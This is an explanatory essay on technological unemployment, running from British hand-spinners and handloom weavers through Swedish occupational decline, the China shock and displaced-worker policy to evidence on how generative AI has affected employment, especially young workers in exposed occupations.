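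Of the places that appear in both Young's survey and the 1834 inquiry, only one had little or irregular work for women around 1770, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834, none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

Young and the parish officials were answering different questions. Farming also changed over those 60 years, so some of the missing work may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to spinning machines. But officials in several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and the timing of the machines' spread fits the loss of work. The evidence for lasting unemployment is strong, though it can't show how many women were without work.

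Historians also disagree about how many people had been spinning. Craig Muldrew suggested perhaps 10 percent of England's population. Schneider's earlier paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, put the figure at up to 20 percent of women and children. Allen (2017) writes in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that the wool industry employed most of the country's women by 1770, which is hard to reconcile with Schneider's estimate. If adult women made up three-tenths of the population, 700,000 spinners would be only about a quarter of adult women, even if none of the spinners were children.

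Historians also disagree about how much each spinner lost. Allen argues that growing demand for wool cloth had raised spinners' pay by the end of the seventeenth century, and that this made even crude spinning machines worth using. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found no such high wages. The disagreement is possible because employers paid mainly by the amount of yarn, so historians have to estimate how much a woman could spin in a week to calculate her weekly wage, as Humphries and Schneider did.

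If spinners were poorly paid, each lost less money than Allen's account implies, but the income still mattered to poor families. Allen agrees that the machines caused large-scale technological unemployment. He adds that without their wives' earnings, farm labourers often fed their families potatoes and porridge instead of bread and beef.

### Handloom weavers

The machines that ruined the spinners at first made weavers better off. Factories produced so much cheap yarn that manufacturers needed many more people to weave it, and the number of cotton handloom weavers rose more than sixfold in 40 years. Allen's figures also show what followed:

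| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. From 1793 to 1817, by Allen's calculation, weavers earned on average about 35 percent more than building labourers. He argues that this good pay helped to end their trade. The first commercial power loom wove only about half as fast as a good hand weaver, but it was still worth installing because hand weavers were so expensive. Mills could also run it for longer hours, and they hired women to work it for less than handloom weavers earned.

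Handloom weavers' earnings collapsed in the 1820s, but most of the decline in their numbers came in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as weavers.

If weavers worked for 40 years, more than a third of those working in 1820 would have retired by 1835. But the total number of weavers fell by only about a fifth, so new weavers must have kept entering the trade even as its pay fell. Between 1835 and 1845 the number fell by two-thirds, far more than retirement could explain, so most of those who left must have done so before retirement age.

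Their losses came during a longer period in which, according to Allen, British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. This lasted through the early nineteenth century, and real wages began to rise around the 1840s. His figures for Lancashire show that building labourers' real earnings rose steadily, while farm labourers' changed little and handloom weavers' fell to bare subsistence. Allen thinks the long debate about living standards in the Industrial Revolution is really about this growing inequality.

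He suggests that new, more productive jobs eventually ended the stagnation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of new tasks would predict, but he doesn't test this. Even if he is right, the improvement came late for a weaver who was 30 in 1820 and 50 by 1840.

### Shrinking occupations in Sweden

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues used government records to follow Swedish workers from 1985, when none of their main group was older than 36, to 2013. They used American government handbooks to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their jobs since the mid-1980s. They then compared workers who had started in those occupations with workers of the same age, sex, education, income and region who had started in others.

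Over the 28 years, workers from the shrinking occupations earned 5 percent less in total than people with similar personal characteristics, a loss of about 17 months' pay. Compared with people who also did similar work in similar industries, they earned 2 percent less, a loss of less than seven months' pay.

Losses were much larger than average among people who already earned little for their occupation. The lowest-paid third lost 8 to 11 percent, or roughly two to three years' pay, and spent 1.2 to 1.4 fewer years in work. Across all workers, unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time and government retraining for about a tenth. Among people aged 37 to 48 in 1985, about half of the lost time came from retiring slightly earlier.

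These figures measure how far workers fell behind others, not how far their pay fell. If technology raised other people's pay by 3 percent, someone who fell 5 percent behind would be only about 2 percent worse off than without it. Edin and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably an upper limit on the average loss. The estimates could also be too low, because workers who leave a shrinking occupation may push down pay in similar ones. When Edin and colleagues left out the occupations most likely to be affected, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

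Only 29 percent of all the Swedish workers studied were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985. Among otherwise similar people, those who started in a shrinking occupation were 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed in it. Swedish occupations could therefore shrink a good deal through ordinary job changes. Sweden spends heavily on retraining, which may have kept workers' losses down. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though those estimates were less precise.

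### After a layoff

People who lose their jobs suddenly do worse than people whose occupations shrink gradually. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms earned about 25 percent less a year in the long run than they otherwise would have. The losses were large even for those who found jobs in similar industries. Edin and colleagues note that losses after mass layoffs are generally larger than those they found in Sweden. A shrinking occupation can lose people gradually through retirement and reduced hiring, whereas a mass layoff puts many people in one place out of work at the same time.

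Firms lay people off for many reasons, most of which have little to do with machines, but technology can still affect how much those people earn afterward. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skills listed in nearly all American online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They concluded that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

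Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job because her employer goes bankrupt. Other firms still hire bookkeepers, but they now want people who know accounting software she has never used. She takes a lower-paid job as a receptionist, where her existing skills are still useful. Braxton and Taska report that their result comes mostly from workers who left the occupations most exposed to technological change. The bookkeeper's lost pay would count towards the 45 percent figure even though a bankruptcy ended her job, so the figure is not the share of layoffs that technology causes.

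Technologies that help an occupation grow can also harm the people already in it. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared patents with descriptions of job tasks and followed individual American workers. Labour-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and a higher risk of job loss for workers of every kind. Labour-augmenting technologies also predicted lower earnings growth, mainly for older and highly paid workers. Autor and colleagues found that augmentation patents increase an occupation's employment, so some of the gains probably go to newcomers who learn the new methods first.

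### Leaving, staying and never starting

An employer can cut its workforce without dismissing anyone if enough people leave each year. Up to 40 percent of telephone operators left in some years. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would keep 60 percent of its operators after one year and 36 percent after two. German factories with robots also cut their workforces mainly by hiring fewer young people. Handloom weavers worked at home and were paid by the piece, so they had no employer who could stop hiring, and people kept entering the trade while its pay collapsed.

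The cases differ more in who lost most. Among telephone operators it was the older women, who had the most experience in the job. In Sweden it was people with low pay for their occupation, while Kogan and colleagues found losses from labour-augmenting technology among the highly paid. These results may be consistent if the loss depends on how much of a worker's pay comes from skills that other employers don't want. Experienced operators and highly paid specialists may owe much of their pay to such skills, while low-paid workers may have less of this pay to lose but more difficulty finding any new job.

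The cases also differ on whether changing occupation causes the harm. Braxton and Taska's results suggest that it does. In Sweden, too, people who left shrinking occupations may have lost more than those who stayed. Edin and colleagues suggest that low earners left because they lost their jobs, while high earners left because they had better options, so the average for all leavers would understate the losses of people who had no choice. But handloom weavers who stayed in their trade lost most of their income.

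When employers shrink a workforce by hiring fewer people, some of the harm falls on young people who would have taken those jobs, and who aren't counted as displaced workers. American women aged 16 to 20 after dial telephones arrived worked in occupations that paid only about 2 percent less on average. The daughters of British hand-spinners often had much worse prospects, since one parish in seven in the 1834 inquiry had no work for women.

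## When do new jobs come too slowly?

American women who came of working age after dial telephones were introduced found other jobs, while British parishes that had lost hand-spinning still had little work for women decades later. The number of people out of work depends on how often workers lose their jobs and how quickly people without jobs find new ones.

Let s be the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal, so that s × employed = f × unemployed. This gives

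unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f).

Suppose 1.5 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 30 percent of the unemployed find one. In a labour force of 1,000, employment is steady when about 952 people have jobs and 48 do not, because about 14 people lose a job each month and about 14 find one.

| Job loss per month (s) | Job finding per month (f) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% |
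| 2% | 30% | 6.3% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 9.1% |

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) uses an average American unemployment spell of 3.75 months, which corresponds to a job-finding rate of about 27 percent a month. Unemployment averaged about 4.2 percent across Richmond's four groups of occupations in early 2026. Together, these figures imply that about 1.2 percent of workers lose their jobs each month. This estimate is rough because the 3.75-month figure comes from research published in 2011.

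Unemployment from a single wave of layoffs falls quickly if hiring stays at its usual rate. In the first row of the table, the gap between actual unemployment and its long-run level shrinks by 31.5 percent a month, so a wave that adds 3 percentage points to the unemployment rate leaves 0.3 points after six months. If only 10 percent of the unemployed found work each month, 1.4 points would remain. Automation can keep unemployment high only if it keeps displacing people or something slows hiring.

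The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work. They no longer count as unemployed, so it also helps to follow the share of all adults who have jobs.

### Retirement, new entrants and skills

If workers' ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career, 2.5 percent of an occupation's original workforce retires each year. An occupation can shrink at up to that rate without layoffs. Farming's share of American jobs fell slightly faster in the twentieth century, by about 3 percent a year.

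People also change occupation before they retire. Beraja and Zorzi put the share who do so at about 10 percent of workers a year in 1980 and use 7.2 percent for more recent decades. At the lower rate, an occupation that hired nobody could shrink by half in about seven years through retirement and ordinary job changes. But the workers who switch need jobs in other occupations, and so do the young people it no longer hires.

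How easily older workers can take the new jobs depends on their skills. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared two periods when new technology raised demand for some occupations held by American men. Electricity and assembly lines favoured machinists, toolmakers and other factory trades after 1900, while information and communication technology favoured scientists, instructors and managers after 1980.

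| | Factory occupations after 1900 | Computing-intensive occupations after 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment relative to other occupations | Grew quickly by 1920 | Grew only after 2000, and half as much over 40 years |
| Relative pay | Rose little | Rose fast in the 1980s, then slowly fell back |
| Who moved in | Older and younger men | Almost only younger men |

After 1980, pay rose long before employment did, which suggests that employers wanted more people than they could find. If employers had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

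Adão and colleagues think the reason was skill. They compared how much manual, routine and cognitive work each occupation involves. In 1900 the growing factory trades were about as similar to other jobs as most occupations were, but in 1980 the computing-intensive occupations were unusually different. Among these, the occupations least like other work added few jobs and had larger pay rises.

Two episodes can differ in many ways, and the researchers tested some other explanations. Moving to a factory in 1900 often meant leaving the countryside for a city, which should have made that transition the slower one. German survey data show that older and younger workers in similar occupations used computers about equally, so computers probably did not suit only the young. No detailed task descriptions exist for 1900, so the researchers assumed that the ranking of occupations by type of task had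 changed little since then.

If older workers cannot switch to new kinds of work, a transition lasts about as long as it takes a new generation to replace them. Replacing them may also become harder, because people learn to do senior work by doing junior work, and automating junior tasks may disrupt the training of new entrants (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026).

### When the new jobs are somewhere else

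China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from about 3 percent in 1991 to almost 18 percent in 2015. Many economists expected workers who lost jobs to this competition to move to other industries or regions, so that a furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, would suffer little more than a similar service worker in Houston.

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared areas whose industries faced more and less Chinese competition. They found that where factory employment fell, overall employment fell by 86 percent as much, so other local jobs made up for little of the loss. Population fell noticeably only among immigrants and among American-born people aged 25 to 39. Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the damage was still there in 2019. It was worse in areas that had few graduates or depended on a narrow range of industries.

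*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study, followed individuals as well as areas, using linked employment records to see who held the jobs in 2000 and in 2019. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. The job figures are percentages of each area's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points.

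| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 | Slightly more than −1 |

By 2019 the exposed areas had gained jobs relative to other areas, which on its own would suggest that they had recovered, but a smaller share of their residents worked. Both were possible because fewer people moved away than from other areas, while young people and immigrants entered the local job market. These newcomers took many of the new jobs, which were mainly in relatively low-paying industries such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care. The original factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing. Those without a degree and those who had earned little fared worst.

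An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, objects that these studies compare areas with one another and do not measure the total effect of trade with China. Autor and colleagues agree that their method cannot measure the national effect. A national gain is quite possible, since cheaper imports benefit buyers everywhere. But the objection does not weaken the evidence that some areas took far longer to recover than others.

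Imports also differ from machines in that an automated factory may stay open and keep buying from local suppliers. But employment has also recovered slowly after shocks other than trade. Autor and colleagues report that coal-mining areas still had lower employment rates more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. Areas that the Great Recession hit hardest had lower employment rates ten years after it ended.

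### Many occupations at once

When one occupation shrinks, its workers can move into others, but this is harder if those occupations are shrinking too. Training places may also run short. Suppose 2.4 million workers need to retrain and colleges can take 100,000 a month. If the workers lose their jobs evenly over two years, each can start training immediately. If they lose their jobs evenly over one year instead, 1.2 million are still waiting to start at the end of that year.

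*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a queue of workers waiting for training places. Some give up waiting and leave the labour force for good. Two economies that eventually automate the same amount of work can therefore end up with different numbers of people out of work, because one automated faster. The result depends on training places staying limited, so the queue matters less if colleges can expand quickly or people learn new work on the job.

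### Wages that don't fall and spending that does

Wages can also slow hiring. Suppose a café could profitably hire a displaced baker as a cook for $360 a week, but its usual wage is $400 and it won't pay newcomers less. If wages stay at $400 while other prices rise by 2 percent a year, the job becomes worth offering after about five years.

*Places versus people* cites research in which Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues use rigid wages to explain temporary unemployment after the rise in Chinese imports. But employment stayed low for almost two decades, probably long enough for wages to adjust, so rigid wages are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

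Flexible wages don't guarantee good jobs either. In much of Latin America, about half of all workers are informal, working without legal protection or social insurance. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) model such an economy in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* In their model, when AI readily replaces formal workers, some of them move into informal work, so unemployment can stay low while job quality falls. The model assumes that both kinds of work pay the same, so it can't measure how much these workers lose.

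Weak spending lowers the job-finding rate in almost every occupation. In the bakery town, shops would not hire if the bakers stopped spending as soon as they lost their jobs. Consistent with this, research that Autor and colleagues cite found that people who lose their jobs in a recession have larger lasting losses in pay than those who lose them at other times. The telephone operators' successors also did worse in cities where the Great Depression was most severe. Central banks and governments can therefore help people who lose their jobs to machines by keeping total spending up, though this does not give them new skills.

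### AI workers in a simulated job market

AI can replace employees, which raises the rate of job loss, and fill vacancies, which lowers the rate at which people find work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* separates the two effects in a simulated job market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people and cost 70 percent of a human wage.

With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, so 21.6 fewer of the 300 people in the simulation have jobs. When dismissals are too expensive for any firm to use, 13 of those jobs still disappear, because AI systems fill vacancies that would otherwise have gone to people. Layoffs account for the other 8.6, so rules against dismissal would prevent less than half of the loss. With an elasticity of 2, layoffs account for a larger share, 7.2 of 12.2 lost jobs. With elasticities of 4 and 8, very few jobs disappear.

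Unemployment also rises more in this simulation when AI is more expensive. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by 9.2 points when AI costs as much as a person, even though firms dismiss nobody, and by 4.1 points when AI costs 70 percent as much. Cheap AI leads firms to expand and open new positions, some of which go to people. Expensive AI doesn't lead to this expansion, but AI applicants still fill many vacancies because they apply constantly and another is always available.

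The simulation has only 25 firms, which start with eight positions each, so there are 200 positions for 300 people. Even without AI, unemployment is about 28 percent. Wages are fixed, no new firms or kinds of work appear, and customers don't spend their savings on anything else. Averaging the results over 30 runs doesn't remove these limits. The simulation shows how AI could reduce employment without many layoffs, but it can't predict how much unemployment would rise in a real economy.

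### Can firms automate too fast?

Even if automation eventually makes everyone richer, firms may adopt it too quickly. Beraja and Zorzi argue this on the grounds that displaced workers often cannot borrow. These workers' income falls when machines take over their work and partly recovers after they move to other occupations. They would like to borrow against that later income, but few lenders would accept a possible future job as security.

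Suppose slower automation would give a displaced worker $1,000 more this year and $1,200 less in five years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, $1,200 in five years is worth $1,087 today, so anyone who can borrow at that rate would refuse the trade. A worker who is behind on the rent might accept it. Firms use the market interest rate to decide when to automate, and they don't take into account displaced workers' urgent need for money.

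In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the best solution would be to give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. If the government cannot do that, a temporary tax on automation can help. They fitted the model to the United States from 1980, when 56 percent of workers had routine jobs. The best tax starts at about 5 percent of investment in automation, rises to between 6 and 7 percent after a decade, and falls to about zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the eventual automation takes 22 years instead of 16.

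The gains and losses are equivalent to these permanent changes in how much people can consume:

| Group | Effect of the tax |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

The tax leaves other workers and later generations slightly worse off and gives workers in automated occupations a larger gain. Automation leaves those workers 1.58 percent worse off than other workers without the tax and 0.60 percent worse off with it. The size of the gain is uncertain. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), a draft of the same paper, put it at about 4 percent, 20 times the published figure. The gain tends to be larger when pay in automated occupations falls behind faster than it did after 1980, which could matter if AI spreads quickly.

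A real tax would face problems that the model leaves out. Officials would have to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them. Capital could also go abroad, as Ricardo worried, but the model has no foreign competitors. And governments may have good reasons to subsidise investment, for instance because firms, like workers, have trouble borrowing. Beraja and Zorzi therefore suggest temporarily reducing subsidies for automation, which would have a similar effect to a tax.

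To help displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to pay them directly an average of about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

### Which policies help?

That programme has produced some of the best evidence on helping displaced workers. It normally requires them to train and extends their unemployment benefits. People aged 50 or over can choose *wage insurance* instead, which pays up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 a year could receive $5,000 a year.

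*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just above and just below the age limit when they lost their jobs. Some disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the study made the same comparison among workers whose applications to the programme had been rejected, and subtracted that difference from the first. It followed about 76,500 workers.

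Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, though the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than people just too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner on average. For a spell of unemployment that would otherwise have lasted a year, this is equivalent to raising the monthly job-finding rate from about 8 percent to 11 percent.

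Wage insurance more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. It is much cheaper than Beraja and Zorzi's payments partly because it mainly gets people back to work sooner, while those payments compensate for a long-lasting loss of pay.

Trials elsewhere have been less successful. A Canadian programme required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and a German one required them to apply before starting work. Few people used either, and neither had a clear, large effect. A programme's rules can matter as much as the amount it pays.

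The evidence for retraining is more mixed. Hyman and colleagues cite a review by the economist David Card and others which found that employment programmes such as training help older workers less. Wage insurance also had larger and quicker effects than the review's averages for training, help with finding a job or subsidies to employers. But in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) concluded from Virginia data that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on jobs and pay. Training takes time to help, so it may look worse in the first few years than later. It is also the only one of these policies aimed directly at the gap between old and new skills.

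Wage insurance, which pays people who take lower-paid jobs, did not make them more likely to change industry or move to another area. It therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem of jobs being in the wrong place, at least for workers around 50. Help with moving might work better for younger people, since those aged 25 to 39 did leave areas exposed to Chinese imports. Less-educated Americans have also moved in response to mass layoffs, according to research cited in *Places versus people*. The alternative is to bring jobs to the area, but that study reports that few researchers have tested whether this repairs the damage from trade. It also finds little support for tariffs as a way to reduce joblessness in particular regions.

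A policy that helps a few thousand people may be less effective when millions need it. Workers with wage insurance may have taken some jobs that other job seekers would have filled, and a comparison of individuals measures only the gain to the insured. If the insurance covered more workers, they would compete with one another more often for the same jobs.

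## What has AI done to employment so far?

American employment has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have found no clear sign that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. But employers have hired fewer young people into the kinds of work that AI does best. Researchers disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

### Total employment

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appeared in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, or how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

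Payroll totals include jobs created by cheaper products, spending in other industries and new kinds of work, but they don't separate these sources. They also can't show how many jobs there would have been without AI. The sample leaves out firms that closed, so employment in it grew faster than in the country as a whole.

Unemployment has risen since 2022, but no faster in jobs exposed to AI than in others. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

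In March 2026 Anthropic published a similar comparison based on how people use its Claude models. Its researchers counted a task as covered if AI could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people already used Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude did alone and half weight to tasks where it assisted. By this measure Claude covered 75 percent of computer programmers' work. Across all computing and mathematical jobs it covered 33 percent of the work, although AI could in theory speed up 94 percent.

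The researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, compared with the 30 percent of workers whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude's records. But they could not have detected a difference much smaller than one percentage point. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, one point among a quarter of workers is about 400,000 people, so AI could have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without the study detecting it. The researchers also couldn't sort people who had never had a job into these groups, because their survey classifies the unemployed by previous occupation.

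A large reorganisation of work should also change the mix of occupations unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale, cited by Anthropic's researchers, tracked that mix in 2025 and found nothing unusual. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that over three years the mix changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Both technologies went on to change work a great deal, so an ordinary pace at the start is weak evidence about what comes later.

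### Young workers in exposed jobs

The payroll figures look very different for workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations, employment grew by about 10 percent.

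The 19 percent shortfall can include young people who found work in other occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and then five who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The two groups now have 95 and 105 people, a gap of almost 10 percent, though everybody has a job. Some movement of this kind has probably happened, because total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent, so young people have still done worse than older workers.

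Most of this does not show up in the national totals. Exposed occupations employed 57 percent of the age group in November 2022. If employment in those occupations had grown by 10 percent, as it did in the others, the whole age group would have about 12 percent more jobs. But the group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, so that shortfall is only about 1 percent of all jobs.

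The gap arose mostly because employers hired less. The rate at which young people left their employers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. German factories with robots also adjusted mostly by hiring less. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, but ADP's figures exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a larger part of pay in many exposed occupations.

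The way people use AI seems to matter as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they tend to work on tasks with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing over tasks was more common by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). Working with Claude had no clear link to young people's employment, but was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. This fits the distinction between automation and augmentation. However, the occupations differ in many other ways, and the records describe existing tasks, so they only partly capture new work.

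Anthropic's researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern in a government survey. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level, relative to other occupations. The difference is barely statistically significant, and some of those who were not hired may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to college. Unemployment among recent graduates has risen, though, reaching 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR.

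### Interest rates and other explanations

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage projects that take years to pay off. Suppose a company can spend $100,000 on programmers' wages to build software that will earn it $115,000 in three years. At an interest rate of 1 percent, those earnings are worth about $111,600 today, so the company hires the programmers. At 5 percent, they are worth about $99,300, which is less than the wages, so the company doesn't hire them.

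The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI. Brookings describes their work and similar results from a separate team led by Morgan Frank. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel from a peak in spring 2022, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

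An equal fall in hiring across age groups can reduce young people's employment more. Suppose a firm employs 40 people aged 22 to 25. About ten of them turn 26 each year, so the firm has to hire ten to keep the group at 40. If it hires eight, the group shrinks by 5 percent in a year, though nobody has lost a job. The firm's older age groups are refilled as younger colleagues age into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown in hiring could therefore hit young workers in AI-exposed jobs harder, since more of them start work at 22 or later. But they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start younger.

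They also tested the rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in ADP's records since 2018.

| Factor taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
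| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates doesn't change the result, but this is a weak test. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. The timing is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening until at least June 2026, even after rates stopped rising and later fell.

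Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, cutting the gap in half, from 18 points to 9. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a plausible range.

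They also concede that the trend began too early for AI to explain all of it. During the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind by about 13 points among young workers in the ADP sample, but by only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points, in professional services, information and finance. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew much faster than others in the Census data. ADP's sample also leans towards large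 firms, so if small firms now hire graduates whom large ones would once have hired, it can record the loss but miss the gain.

SIEPR researchers note that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline in employment among young workers was not notable until 2024. An effect of AI is more believable in 2024 than in 2022, when AI models were still very limited. The fall in hiring just before and after ChatGPT's release probably had other causes.

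### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't avoids some of these problems, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and that choice may be related to their hiring plans. To address this, Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the timing of contract reviews at 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft service. These companies employ 38 percent of American programmers. In January 2023, GitHub launched an AI coding assistant, Copilot, for business customers. Large companies find it easiest to buy new software when they review an existing contract, and the dates of GitHub's contract reviews were set before Copilot existed. Companies with early reviews were therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

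A year after their reviews, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. Since only about one company in five adopted Copilot because of its review, the effect on those companies must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it was 29 percent fewer hires per quarter, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. Departures did not increase. Hiring of accountants did not fall, which makes a general hiring freeze at review time unlikely.

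These figures already include any extra hiring that occurred because cheaper programming led a company to write more software. Raymond and Dillon can't measure that extra demand because their data cover workers, not the amount of software written. They also can't tell whether people these companies didn't hire found work at smaller employers, or whether competitors lost business and cut jobs. The finding is contrary to the commercial interest of Microsoft, where Dillon works.

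The study also supports part of the interest-rate argument. At companies that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon conclude that conditions across the economy explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied a much wider range of work in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as having adopted AI if its advertisements described jobs that use generative AI, and followed its foreign subsidiaries. The share of junior staff fell at these subsidiaries compared with similar ones elsewhere, mainly because senior employment grew. For example, if a subsidiary with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires ten more seniors, its junior share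 falls from 40 to about 36 percent, even though it still has 40 juniors.

They also found signs of modest growth in total employment and productivity, as expected if lower costs let adopters expand. So a falling share of junior workers is not by itself evidence that AI destroys junior jobs. But a study of adopting firms can't show whether they grew at the expense of competitors, as happened in the town with two bakeries.

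The most optimistic result comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) covers more than 21,000 American firms whose AI spending Ramp's economists could match to staffing records. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over the following two years. All of the growth came from the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, initially about $30 a month. Entry-level employment at these firms rose by 12 percent.

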